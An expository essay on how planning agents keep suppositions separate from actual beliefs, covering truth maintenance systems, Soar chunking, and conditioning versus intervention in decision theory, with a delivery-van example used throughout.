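# How agents keep counterfactual and actual reasoning apart in planning

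## Supposing something in order to plan

Planning means choosing an action by working out beforehand what each available action would lead to. Anything that does this is an agent in the sense common to decision theory and artificial intelligence research, whether it is a person with a map, a chess program, or the software that routes a delivery van. Most of what an agent considers while planning never happens. If it compares five routes and takes one, its reasoning about the other four concerns journeys it never makes. The agent has to use such reasoning to decide what to do in the actual world without mistaking any of it for a description of that world.

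A supposition is a premise that an agent adopts for the sake of reasoning, whether or not it believes it. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, treat supposing as a provisional revision of belief. A person accepts the premise for a while, adjusts her other opinions to fit it, and judges what follows. Her actual beliefs are the ones she holds outside any supposition. When the premise is false, the result is a counterfactual, a claim about what would be the case if the premise were true. (Philosophers often use the word more loosely, to include claims whose premise may be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of someone who says that arsenic would have produced exactly the symptoms Jones now has, and who may well mean that Jones took arsenic.) A planner also supposes things it is unsure of and actions it has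 not yet chosen.

To plan, the agent needs a world model, which represents how states of the world follow from earlier states and actions, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. It starts from its actual beliefs about the present, supposes that it takes one of its actions, and uses the world model to derive the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds the products to get the action's expected utility. Then it drops that supposition and does the same for the next action. After evaluating all of them, it picks the action with the highest expected utility.

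Take a delivery agent with one parcel, a van that leaves at nine, and two roads. The mountain pass is the short way, and the agent gives it a probability of 0.7 of being open. If the pass is open, the parcel arrives by noon, an outcome worth 10. If it is closed, the van has to turn back, and that is worth −20. The valley road is always open, gets the parcel there at three in the afternoon, and is worth 2. The expected utility of the pass is

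0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 7 − 6 = 1,

so the agent should take the valley road. To find this out it had to suppose that it drove over an open pass, and then that it drove up to a closed one. It believed neither, and neither will happen.

A plan can also be a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. If a reliable sign at the fork showed whether the pass was open, the agent could choose the policy "take the pass if it is open and the valley road if it is closed", which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. It could choose this policy at the depot without believing that the pass was open.

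### What may leave a supposition

A faulty version of the agent stores its suppositions in the same memory as its actual beliefs. While evaluating the pass, it writes "the pass is open" there, derives "the parcel arrives by noon", and writes that down too. It then deletes the premise, finishes the comparison correctly and chooses the valley road, but it leaves the conclusion in memory. A routine that updates customers reads the conclusion and sends them a message that the parcel will arrive by noon, and the parcel arrives at three.

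This is a leak, which occurs when an agent uses something it established only under a supposition as a fact about the actual world. The agent correctly inferred that the parcel would arrive by noon if the pass was open and the van drove over it. But it was unsure whether the pass was open, and because it chose the valley road, the van would not drive over the pass.

A leak can also change the agent's choice. If the agent still has "the pass is open" in memory when it compares the roads, it values the pass at 10 and the other road at 2, so it takes the pass, even though that trip is worth only 1 on its actual evidence. A much smaller leak can have the same effect. If the pass has probability p of being open, it is worth 30p − 20, which exceeds 2 when p is above 22/30, or about 0.733. An agent whose probability drifts from 0.7 to 0.74 merely because it has been imagining an open pass will therefore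 take the wrong road.

An agent can keep some results of a supposition after dropping it. It can store the conditional "if the pass is open and the van takes it, the parcel arrives by noon", or tell it to the customer, because the conditional includes the premises. It can also keep its choice of road, which it bases on the conditionals for both roads and the probability it actually assigns to the pass being open. It may also keep a record that it made the supposition and what it derived. But it must not keep the conclusion "the parcel arrives by noon" without the premises.

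A conditional still needs care after the agent has dropped the supposition that produced it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, adding a condition to the "if" part of a counterfactual can make a true one false. A match would have lit if struck, but not if struck in a room without oxygen. Similarly, "if the pass is open, arrival is by noon" fails when the pass is open but a tyre bursts. Philosophers also disagree about what the agent has stored. Edgington (2008) argues that a conditional judgement is not a factual claim but a judgement about the "then" part under the supposition of the "if" part. The dispute matters little for a planner, because on either view it may keep the whole conditional but not the "then" part alone.

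Ordinary language does little to distinguish a report from a step in somebody's deliberation. "The pass is open, so we're there by noon" can be either. Djordjevic (2020) distinguishes the antecedent of a conditional from two kinds of premise in an argument, and claims that ordinary speech often conflates the three.

People are fairly good at keeping suppositions separate from beliefs, and psychologists have studied this most closely in pretend play. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich propose that the mind has a separate workspace, the "Possible World Box", which holds a description of how things would be under some set of assumptions. They suspect that it may have evolved for tasks such as conditional planning. The same inference mechanism works on beliefs and on the contents of the box, but the conclusions drawn in the box are kept out of a person's beliefs, a separation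 Nichols and Stich call "cognitive quarantine". Their own evidence for this quarantine is slight. Ten college students acted out scenes such as a meal in a restaurant, and in informal interviews none said they had ever thought the scene was real. People do remember accurately after a game what they pretended, so they believe that they supposed something without believing that it was true.

Gendler (2003), in *On the relation between pretense and belief*, calls the same thing "quarantining" and describes it partly in terms of action. The player does not let attitudes towards the imagined situation guide what she does in the actual world. Quarantining sometimes fails. *Belief and pretense* (2006), a reply to Gendler, discusses "imaginative contagion", in which imagining something has effects like those of believing it.

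### What may enter a supposition

Gendler pairs quarantining with "mirroring". A child who pretends to tip a teapot over the table expects the table to be wet within the game, because tipping a real teapot would wet it. A planner likewise has to bring actual beliefs into what it supposes. It cannot work out an arrival time from "the pass is open" alone; it also needs its beliefs about the length of the road, the speed of the van and the hour of departure. This raises the question of which beliefs it may bring in.

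An agent that supposes something in order to plan cannot bring all its beliefs into the supposition. Nichols and Stich consider the simple proposal that everything a person believes goes into the same mental "box" as the premise. They reject it because the box would then hold both "this cup is full" and "this cup is empty". They add a filter that removes whatever conflicts with the premise, using the same mechanism that revises beliefs when someone learns a surprising fact. They admit they do not know how the filter tells which beliefs to remove. This is a form of the frame problem, the long-standing difficulty of specifying which beliefs a change leaves untouched.

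Philosophers met this difficulty earlier. In *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals*, Goodman (1947) asked what makes a sentence such as "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" true when nobody struck the match. Striking a match lights it only under certain conditions, such as oxygen, a dry match and light wind, and anyone who asserts the sentence assumes that these conditions held. But they cannot also assume every other fact about the actual situation, because one of those facts is that the match did not light.

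Requiring logical consistency does not rule out keeping the fact that the match did not light, since a match can be struck and fail to light. But keeping that fact can lead to the wrong counterfactual. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" relies on the generalisation that well-made, dry matches light when struck (in enough oxygen, and so on). Chateaubriand (2011) explains that this can be restated to say that a well-made match that is struck and does not light is not dry. If we hold fixed that the match did not light, but not that it was dry, the same generalisation supports "If I had struck this match, it would not have been dry."

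The delivery agent can make the same mistake. Suppose its schedule for the valley road includes "the parcel arrives at three". The agent then supposes that it takes the pass and finds it open. If it holds the three o'clock arrival fixed and knows that the drive over the pass takes three hours, it can conclude that the van would break down on the way. Here the agent has wrongly brought an actual belief into the supposition, rather than letting a supposed one out.

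Goodman proposed admitting only facts that are "cotenable" with the supposition. A fact is cotenable if it is not the case that it would have been false had the supposition been true. The test gives the right results for the match, since it admits the fact that the match was dry and excludes the fact that it did not light. But the test is itself a counterfactual, so evaluating one counterfactual requires evaluating others first, and Goodman saw that this made the definition circular. Checking facts one at a time is also not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* gives the example of two facts, that the room is dark and that a dark room requires an unstruck match. Each is compatible with striking the match, but together they rule it out.

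An agent's beliefs about what she is supposing also have to stay out of the supposition, but for a different reason. Swanson, in *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, imagines someone deciding whether to look for an umbrella. She supposes that it is raining and that she does not accept that it is, and concludes that she will not look and will get wet. The supposition is coherent, but while she makes it she knows that she is temporarily accepting that it is raining, and adding that knowledge to the supposition produces a contradiction. Swanson proposes keeping acceptances apart when the reasons for them have nothing in common. The agent accepts that it is raining in order to reason from it, and accepts that she accepts it only because she has noticed what she is doing. Her ordinary beliefs stay available, since one reason for having them is to reason from suppositions.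 This works for the case it addresses, but Swanson explicitly sets aside suppositions that conflict with what the agent already accepts, which are the ones that troubled Goodman.

Most later theorists have answered Goodman by appealing to context, arguing that what a speaker holds fixed depends on what she is trying to find out. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) describes two people on a high roof with no net below. One tells the other that if she were to jump, she would die. The other replies that she has no death wish, so if she were to jump, there would be a net. Neither seems to have said anything false, because the first holds the missing net fixed and the second holds her own good sense fixed. A careful delivery agent could likewise say, "If I were to take the pass it would be open, since I never drive up to a closed road." This may be a fair remark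 about its habits, but it is no reason to take the pass, because driving up the mountain does not clear the snow.

Causal counterfactuals, then, seem right for choosing an action. They hold fixed whatever the supposed action does not causally influence. This lets an agent escape Goodman's circle, provided it already knows what influences what, but a record of what happened may not contain that knowledge. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, an online essay, illustrates this with a resistor that carries one milliamp at one volt. The readings are the same whether the power supply fixes the voltage or the current. Replacing the resistor with one of a different resistance would change only the current in the first case and only the voltage in the second. Someone who had only the original readings could not tell which quantity to hold fixed.

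An agent with a probabilistic model can suppose something in two standard ways, conditioning and intervention. Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, illustrate both with an office fire alarm. Conditioning means revising probabilities as one would on learning that something is true. An employee who conditions on the alarm's ringing comes to expect an evacuation and thinks a fire more likely than before. Intervention, written do(x), means setting a variable to the value x by hand in a causal model, which cuts its links to its usual causes. An employee who supposes in this way that the alarm rings still expects an evacuation, but thinks a fire no more likely than before. Decision theorists have long disputed which operation suits a supposed action, and the two can give the same action quite different values.

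### Leaks, false beliefs and poor models

An agent can make a wrong promise to a customer even without a leak. Suppose the radio reports that the pass is open, and the agent believes it, promises to arrive by noon, and meets a barrier halfway up. This error comes from an ordinary false belief based on bad evidence about the actual world, and better evidence would have prevented it. Or suppose the pass is open, but the world model allows three hours for a drive that takes six. Then the conditional "if the pass is open, I will arrive by noon" is false, and the agent needs a better model, because it would be wrong however strictly it kept its suppositions apart from its beliefs.

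Neither repair helps with a leak, because the leaking agent may already have excellent evidence and an accurate model. It lacks a record of which conclusions depended on a premise it has since dropped. To tell the cases apart, one can remove the supposition and check what reason for the belief remains. The agent that heard the radio report still has the report as a reason, while the leaking agent has none. By the same test, a planner with a false model need not be leaking, even if its designers made the model false on purpose, as long as it does not treat what it derives from the model as fact about the world it acts in.

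A supposition that leaks into an agent's beliefs can also be true. The agent that keeps "the pass is open" in memory takes the pass and, if its probability of 0.7 was well calibrated, arrives by noon, as promised, about seven times in ten. Someone who checked only whether its messages came true would find it usually right.

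## Recording which conclusions rest on an assumption

The leaking delivery agent deleted a premise but kept a conclusion that depended on it. Natural deduction, a style of formal proof modelled on ordinary argument, has a rule against this. To try out a premise, a reasoner opens a subproof, writes the premise at the top as an assumption, and derives what she can below it, marking those lines with a box or an indent. When she closes the subproof, she may write a conditional underneath, with the assumption as its "if" part and a line from the subproof as its "then" part. This step discharges the assumption, so the conditional does not depend on it.

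For a van sent over the mountain pass, the proof might run:

1. The tank is full.
2. If the pass is open and the tank is full, the parcel arrives by noon.
3. (Assumption) The pass is open.
4. (Under 3) The pass is open and the tank is full.
5. (Under 3) The parcel arrives by noon.
6. If the pass is open, the parcel arrives by noon.

Lines 1 and 2 are actual beliefs, and line 6 depends only on them. The leaking agent adds a line 7, "the parcel arrives by noon", and gives line 5 as the reason. This step is invalid because line 5 is in a closed subproof, so later lines can't cite it. Deleting line 3 only hides the error, since line 5 then looks like an actual belief. The agent could validly derive line 7 from line 6 if it also had "the pass is open" as a line outside the subproof, supported by separate evidence such as the sign at the fork.

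Discharge keeps the premise attached to the conclusion, but it does not make the resulting conditional a good one to plan with. The rule governs only what leaves a subproof, so a reasoner may bring in any line above it, including "the parcel arrives at three", even if that line would be false under the assumption. Goodman's cotenability requirement was meant to exclude such lines. Elementary logic also treats a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false, so an agent that is certain the pass is closed can prove "if the pass is open, the parcel arrives yesterday".

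### Labels

A planning program may draw thousands of inferences, drop a supposition and take it up again an hour later. It would waste most of its work if it threw away every subproof it closed. A truth maintenance system (TMS) keeps a record instead. The program's reasoner reports each inference to the TMS, and the TMS works out which statements currently stand. In *Truth Maintenance* (1990), McAllester traces the idea of a separate truth maintenance module to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT.

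The motive for recording assumptions was largely efficiency. De Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) gives a toy search over three variables with two possible values each. Trying every combination takes 24 time-consuming calculations. A search that goes back one choice whenever it meets a contradiction takes 14, and eight of those are easy to avoid, mostly by recording what each earlier inference depended on. An agent can use the same record to keep its suppositions apart from its beliefs.

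De Kleer's system gives every statement a node. A justification records the last step in deriving a node by linking it to the nodes from which the program directly inferred it. Some nodes are assumptions, and a set of assumptions is called an environment. Each node has a label that records the assumptions it ultimately depends on, as a list of environments that are each enough to derive the node.

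The TMS computes the labels itself and ensures that they meet four conditions. Every environment in a label must be consistent, and the node must follow from it. The label must also be complete, meaning that every consistent environment from which the node follows contains one of those listed. Finally, no listed environment may contain another, which keeps out superfluous assumptions.

Suppose the delivery agent is planning the drive over the pass, assuming that the pass is open and the tank is full. The table shows the agent's nodes before and after a report that the pass is closed. Labels have double braces because each label is a set of sets.

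| Node | Inferred from | Label before the report | Label after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van leaves at nine | nothing (a premise) | {{ }} | {{ }} |
| The pass is open | an assumption | {{pass open}} | empty |
| The tank is full | an assumption | {{tank full}} | {{tank full}} |
| The drive takes three hours | the pass is open | {{pass open}} | empty |
| The van makes no fuel stop | the tank is full | {{tank full}} | {{tank full}} |
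| The parcel arrives by noon | the van leaves at nine; the drive takes three hours; the van makes no fuel stop | {{pass open, tank full}} | empty |

The departure time's label contains the empty environment, so the departure time holds no matter what the agent assumes. The TMS builds the label of "the parcel arrives by noon" by taking one environment from each of the three nodes it is derived from and merging them.

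When the report arrives, the agent enters "the pass is closed" as a premise and tells the TMS that this contradicts "the pass is open". The TMS records {pass open} as a nogood, de Kleer's word for a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, and removes every environment that contains the nogood. The noon arrival has no environment left, so an agent that relied on both assumptions stops believing in it. It still believes that the van needs no fuel stop.

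The conditional survives because the TMS keeps the justifications. They still record that an open pass means a three-hour drive, and that a three-hour drive that starts at nine and has no stops ends by noon. De Kleer insists on keeping nodes with empty labels because a later justification may give them a consistent environment again.

However, premises in this system are permanent, and radio reports are sometimes wrong. A more careful agent would make "the pass is closed" depend on the assumption "the report is accurate". The nogood is then {pass open, report accurate}, and the noon arrival keeps its label of {pass open, tank full}. The agent's beliefs then depend on which assumptions it accepts. If it accepts that the report is accurate and the tank is full, it does not accept that the pass is open, so it does not believe in the noon arrival. If it later finds that the radio was describing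 another pass, and a driver tells it that this one is open, it can believe in the noon arrival again without a new derivation.

The agent can test for leaks by keeping a list of the assumptions it actually accepts. It may treat a conclusion as an actual belief only if that list contains every assumption in at least one environment from the conclusion's label. Computers can make this comparison quickly. Checking whether a node is "in" is not enough, because de Kleer calls a node "in" when it holds under at least one consistent set of assumptions, whether or not anyone accepts them. If a messaging routine treated every "in" node as a belief, it would send a message promising the parcel by noon merely because the agent had considered the idea.

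In Doyle's system, each node is either "in", meaning believed, or "out", and the nodes that are in make up the program's only context. A justification can require some nodes to be in and others to be out, so the assumption "the pass is open" can stay in as long as "the pass is closed" is out. When the report brings "the pass is closed" in, the assumption goes out, and so does the conclusion about arriving at noon. The two systems handle this one event equally well.

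When the agent compares roads, its marks don't distinguish a supposition from a belief. To explore the pass in a single context, it has to mark "the pass is open" as "in", just as it would if it believed the pass was open. Doyle's records let the system withdraw the noon arrival afterwards, which the leaking agent of the previous section could not do, but a customer message sent in the meantime would still be wrong. Switching back and forth between assumptions is also hard. According to de Kleer, the only direct way to change an assumption is to introduce a contradiction, which the program cannot then remove. He was criticising a rival design from what he admitted was a somewhat simplistic sketch of it, but the difficulty follows from having one mark per node.

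De Kleer had met this difficulty in LOCAL, his program for finding faults in electronic circuits. LOCAL assumed that each component was working and predicted what the instruments should read. In a faulty circuit the predictions eventually conflict, and at least one of the assumptions behind the conflict must be false. To find it, the program has to keep the incompatible predictions and record which components each one relied on. A planner faces the same problem when it considers both "the van takes the pass" and "the van takes the valley road", which cannot both be true. If the agent labels each conclusion with its assumptions, the contradiction rules out only conclusions that need both, and the agent can go on working out each road separately.

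### Writing to the live state

Many planners keep a single data structure, called a state, instead of separate labelled statements. The state holds the van's position, the fuel in its tank, the time and so on, and the planner looks ahead by changing these values. It should do this on a copy, so that the live state, on which it bases its real actions, stays the same. It applies "drive over the pass" to the copy, updating the van's position, fuel and time, then scores the outcome and discards the copy.

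If the program applies the imagined action to the live state by mistake, the agent's fuel record drops as if the van had made the drive. Suppose the van has 60 litres, the pass takes 40 and the valley road takes 30. After the agent looks ahead over the pass, its live state shows 20 litres, so it rejects the valley road even though the van has twice the fuel it needs. A dependency record doesn't help here, because the program has overwritten the 60 with an unlabelled 20.

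The mistake is easy to make with a partial copy. A program may duplicate the outer record of a state while both versions still point to the same record for the van, so that a change made through the copy also changes the original. (Agents that learn from simulated states can corrupt their learned values too, which is a different fault.)

Soar is an architecture for building agents out of if-then rules. When a Soar agent does not know what to do next, for example because two actions look equally good, it reaches an impasse and opens a substate, a separate workspace for solving that problem. The state it came from is the superstate. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, defines a result as anything created in the substate that is linked to a superstate. Everything attached to a result also becomes a result, so where a program writes a single link can determine whether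 many other items become results.

Soar decides what leaves a substate by what it is attached to. If a look-ahead builds its own van inside the substate and moves that, the imagined journey stays there. If it records the imagined position on the superstate's van, the position is a result by definition, even if the agent never concludes that the van has moved. The programmer therefore has to build the copy to keep imagined moves out of the superstate.

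A program can also save snapshots of its whole database and restore them later, but de Kleer objects that what it learns in one snapshot does not readily transfer to another. An agent that works out in one copy that the tank has enough fuel for 60 kilometres may have to work it out again in the next. Labelling each conclusion with its assumptions avoids this repetition, because a conclusion that never depended on the choice of road is available for both roads.

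### Learned rules that have lost a premise

When a substate produces a result, Soar agents can also save the reasoning behind it as a new rule, or chunk, through a mechanism called chunking. According to *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987), a chunk's conditions are the features of the original situation that the agent tested while working on the problem, and its actions are the results. The next time those conditions hold, the rule fires at once and the agent does not have to repeat the reasoning.

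The agent closes the substate and keeps a conditional without the intermediate steps, much as a logician discharges an assumption. Steier and colleagues report that most of the chunks that help Soar choose between actions come from look-ahead, so the "then" part of the conditional is typically a preference such as "take the pass". The conditional is reliable only if its "if" part is complete.

A rule that an agent learns from solving a problem can leave out some of the conditions its conclusion depends on. Steier and colleagues give the example of an agent built in Soar, which stores what it learns as rules called chunks. The agent looks for the highest number in a set by comparing each number with the highest so far, and it finishes when none are left. Given 3, 9 and 4, it correctly answers 9. But Soar detects that nothing is left to compare by reaching an impasse, where no further rule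 can fire, and the chunk omits the reasons for that impasse. The chunk can therefore pick 9 again when the set also contains 12. According to Steier and colleagues, including the missing reasons might be logically possible but is computationally intractable, and the resulting rule could be slower than solving the problem afresh.

The Soar manual calls a rule over-general if it can apply where the original reasoning would never have occurred. One of the causes it lists closely fits the delivery agent. Suppose the agent opens a substate to choose between the two roads, copies in any closures from the morning bulletin, finds none, and chooses the pass. That choice relied on the absence of closures. Soar can include an absence in a chunk if the agent checked for it in the superstate, but it ignores absences within the substate because it has no practical way to work out why something was not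 there. The learned rule therefore selects the pass whenever these two roads compete. On the first day of snow, the bulletin lists a closure, but the rule still fires and the agent sets off up the mountain. Since the rule has settled the choice, there is no impasse and no look-ahead, so the agent never checks the closures.

Other omissions have the same effect. If an agent uses an option only as a last resort, the result depends on the other options having failed, but the chunk leaves out that condition. The agent may also recall a fact from long-term memory directly into the substate, where Soar treats it as local and does not make it a condition. In both cases the chunk looks like a properly discharged conditional but lacks a premise. When it fires, the agent treats the conclusion as settled without checking that premise.

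The manual's standard of correctness suggests a way to look for such rules. If someone blocks a correct rule from firing, the agent should return to a substate, reason as it did originally, and reach the same result. If someone blocked the road rule on a snowy morning, the agent would check the bulletin again and go down the valley.

Programmers can prevent some of these errors. If they keep the list of closures in the superstate and have the agent check it there, "no closure is listed" becomes a condition of the rule. They can also make Soar reject any rule whose derivation relied on a local absence, but in some agents such absences are so common that this stops all learning. Soar accepts such rules by default. It also leaves out the reasons for choosing one step over another unless the programmer asks for them, because tracking them slows the agent down. Version 9.6.0 has only one optional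 filter against incorrect rules, although according to the manual it is theoretically possible to detect nearly all the sources of error.

A bad rule is awkward to repair afterwards, because chunking adds rules and never changes old ones. In *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, Laird proposes correcting the agent's decisions and leaving its stored knowledge alone. The delivery agent would reconsider its choice of the pass and override it. This needs no change to the architecture, but the faulty rule stays in memory, so the correction has to apply wherever the rule does. Laird, Yager and colleagues built Robo-Soar, which controls a robot arm that moves blocks. It corrects its knowledge partly by taking a person's advice about which features of a situation are relevant. Over-general rules often lack this information, but the method depends on an adviser who has it.

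*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) deals with a related problem, in which assumptions persist inside a subtask and can lead to contradictions. It argues for building the safeguard into the architecture, which can guarantee consistency for every task. A safeguard written into the knowledge for one task fails wherever the programmer forgot something. Soar's over-general rules support the argument, since most of the remedies in the manual depend on programmers remembering where to put a fact.

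### What the records cost

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets of them, so 20 assumptions give 1,048,576. De Kleer's system avoids listing them all by storing only the smallest sets of assumptions, called environments, that are sufficient for each node. This relies on the fact that programs rarely need to find everything that holds in a context and usually only check whether one particular node does.

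The labels can still become very large. For example, a route might have ten stretches, and the van might get through each on time if either of two assumptions holds. If all twenty assumptions are different, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest sets of assumptions under which the whole trip succeeds, and the label of "the parcel arrives on time" has to list every one. De Kleer does not claim that his system suits every task. It is designed to find all the solutions to a problem, and a program that needs only one, as many planners do, has to do extra work to stop it from finding the rest.

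A more serious limitation is that labels contain only the assumptions somebody declared. The TMS treats each statement as an unanalysed symbol, and its only information about roads or fuel comes from the justifications it receives. If the program infers the noon arrival from an open pass and leaves the tank out of the justification, the label will be {pass open}. That label satisfies all of de Kleer's tests, since he defines them relative to the recorded justifications.

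The label in the table, {pass open, tank full}, has a gap of this kind, because the parcel arrives by noon only if the van also takes the pass. Suppose the agent learns that the pass is open and the tank is full, but takes the valley road anyway to collect a second parcel. Both assumptions are now actual beliefs, so the noon arrival passes the test for a leak, and the agent promises the customer a noon delivery that won't happen. The agent has to record the action it is imagining as an assumption too, even though the action may seem more like the subject of the reasoning than a premise.

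An agent should therefore treat a conclusion as an actual belief only when it can list everything the conclusion rests on, including its own supposed actions, and actually believes all of it. If the list is incomplete, the agent should not store the conclusion as if the list were complete. Soar follows this policy in one case. It does not add a rule to its memory when the look-ahead that produced the rule chose a step at random, because the same situation could lead to a different result next time.

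## When an imagined action is taken as evidence

An agent can correctly mark its conclusions as depending on its own supposed action, such as "the van takes the pass", and still suppose the action in the wrong way. If it conditions on the action, as if someone had told it that the van had taken the pass, the supposition may change what it believes about the road.

### The road report

Suppose the delivery agent learned about the mountain pass from the records of earlier drivers. The pass was open on 70% of days. Each driver had read a road report before setting out, and drivers took the pass on 90% of open days and 10% of closed days. The agent has no report for today.

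To evaluate the pass by conditioning, the agent works out how often the road was open on the days when a driver took it. Drivers took an open pass on 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of all days and a closed one on 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so

P(open | take the pass) = 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.955.

The pass is worth 30p − 20 when it has probability p of being open, which now comes to about 8.6. The valley road is worth 2, so the agent drives up the mountain. If it intervenes instead of conditioning, the probability stays at 0.7, the pass is still worth 1, and the agent takes the valley road. Conditioning changes the agent's choice although it has learned nothing about today's snow. If it conditioned every morning, it would find the pass open on seven days in ten and average 1 per trip, not 8.6.

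In general, let s be a hidden cause, such as the state of the road, and a an action that does not affect it. Then

P(s | a) = P(s) × P(a | s) / P(a), but P(s | do(a)) = P(s).

Conditioning multiplies the probability of each hidden cause by P(a | s), the chance of the action given that cause, then rescales the results so they sum to one. Intervention leaves this factor out. On the mountain, the factor is 0.9 for an open road and 0.1 for a closed one, so conditioning multiplies the odds of an open road by nine, from 7:3 to 21:1. A much weaker correlation would also change the choice. If drivers took the pass on 60% of open days and 50% of closed ones, conditioning would raise the probability of an open road only to about 0.737, but the pass would then be worth 2.1.

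The figure of 0.955 applies to a driver who chose the pass after reading the report. The agent derived it only by supposing such a choice, so using it as the chance that the actual road is open is a leak. Dependency records do not catch this leak. Once the agent chooses the pass, "the van takes the pass" becomes one of its actual beliefs, so everything it derived under that assumption passes the check, and the customer gets a confident promise of delivery by noon.

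### Imaging

The philosopher David Lewis described a third way to suppose something, which he called imaging. Conditioning on a premise discards every possibility in which the premise is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Imaging instead takes the probability of each possibility in which the premise is false and moves it to the most similar possibility in which the premise is true.

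| Possibility | Before supposing | Conditioning on the pass | Imaging on the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass open, van takes it | 0.63 | 0.955 | 0.70 |
| Pass open, van takes the valley road | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass closed, van takes it | 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| Pass closed, van takes the valley road | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.07 moves up one row, because the possibility most like "open, valley road" is the one where the pass is still open and only the van's route differs. The 0.27 moves to "closed, takes the pass" for the same reason. The probability that the pass is open therefore stays at 0.7, as it does under intervention.

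This result depends on how similarity is judged. Someone might think a van on a closed mountain road is so unusual that the closest alternative to "closed, valley road" is one where the van takes the pass because it is open. The 0.27 would then go to the top row, giving an open pass a probability of 0.97 and the trip a value of 9.1. This is the cautious driver's reasoning that "if I were to take the pass it would be open". Imaging therefore suits planning only if the measure of similarity is causal, and it needs the same causal knowledge as intervention. Theorists have interpreted imaging in several ways. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, uses a simple interpretation, in which the imaged probability of s is the probability that s would be the case if the agent acted.

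Imaging does have one technical advantage over conditioning, since it works even for an action the agent is certain it will not take. Conditioning divides by the probability of the action, so it is undefined when that probability is zero. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, therefore require the agent's model to give every action some probability, so that the agent can deliberate about it.

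### The case for conditioning

Evidential decision theory evaluates actions by conditioning on them, so it recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory uses intervention or imaging instead. The evidential theory looks foolish in the mountain pass example, but its defenders have a better case in Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

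Everitt and colleagues consider a version where the predictor is wrong 1% of the time and the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty before the agent considers its choice. Conditioning on taking one box makes the box 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. Conditioning on taking both gives 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Intervening on the choice leaves the probability at one half, so the expected payoff is $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. The causal agent takes both boxes whatever probability it starts from, because the second box adds $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. The evidential agent takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

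The formulas are the same as on the mountain, but here the correlation survives when the agent acts on it. The drivers' choices tracked the snow because they had read the report. If an agent without the report relies on that correlation, its own choice won't track the snow. The predictor, however, has predicted this agent, including any reasoning it might do about correlations. Agents who take one box usually leave with a million, while those who take both usually leave with a thousand. Defenders of evidential theory hold that a correlation should count if it persists through the agent's own deliberation.

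Causal theorists answer that the million is already either in the box or not when the agent chooses. The predictor has rewarded a certain kind of agent, and taking one box now does not change which kind the agent was when the prediction was made. Philosophers remain divided. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured taking both boxes, 21.3% favoured taking one, and nearly half favoured neither. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers end up with, which favours taking one box. They add that such predictors can be realistic, since employers predict whether staff are trustworthy and a program's opponent may be able to read its source code.

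By the same standard, they count the toxoplasmosis problem against evidential theory. Half the population carries a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An infected person pets a kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite −10. Conditioning on the act makes petting worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and refraining worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so the evidential agent doesn't pet the kitten. Petting has no effect on whether the agent is infected, so intervention keeps the probability of infection at 0.5 either way, which makes petting worth −4 and refraining −5.

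(Philosophers more often tell this story about smoking. In Kocurek's version, a brain lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless.)

Evidential theorists answer with the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. The parasite has to influence the choice somehow, presumably by producing an urge, and the agent can feel the urge before it decides. Suppose infected people feel it with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2, and the parasite affects petting in no other way. An agent that feels the urge should already assign probability 0.8 to having the parasite, and whether it then pets the kitten adds no further information. Petting is worth −7 and refraining 0.8 × (−10) = −8. Without the urge, the figures are −1 and −2. An evidential agent that conditions on everything it knows therefore pets the kitten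 in both cases.

The defence also works in the mountain example. The report linked the drivers' choices to the snow, and the agent knows it hasn't seen one. If it conditions on "I take the pass, having seen no report", the drivers' 90% and 10% do not apply to it, and the probability stays at 0.7. So evidential theory does not require the leak, which arose because the agent used statistics about informed drivers as if they described an uninformed one.

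Causal theorists reply that the defence requires a lot of self-knowledge. A parasite might bias the agent's calculations without producing any urge the agent could notice, and a learned model may not record which inputs drove the choices in its data. Causal theory gives the right answer for the kitten whether or not the agent has this self-knowledge. The defence may also undermine the evidential case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies only on motives that the agent can observe in itself, then conditioning on those motives removes the correlation there too, and the evidential agent takes both boxes. It takes one box only if the predictor's evidence goes beyond what the agent knows about itself.

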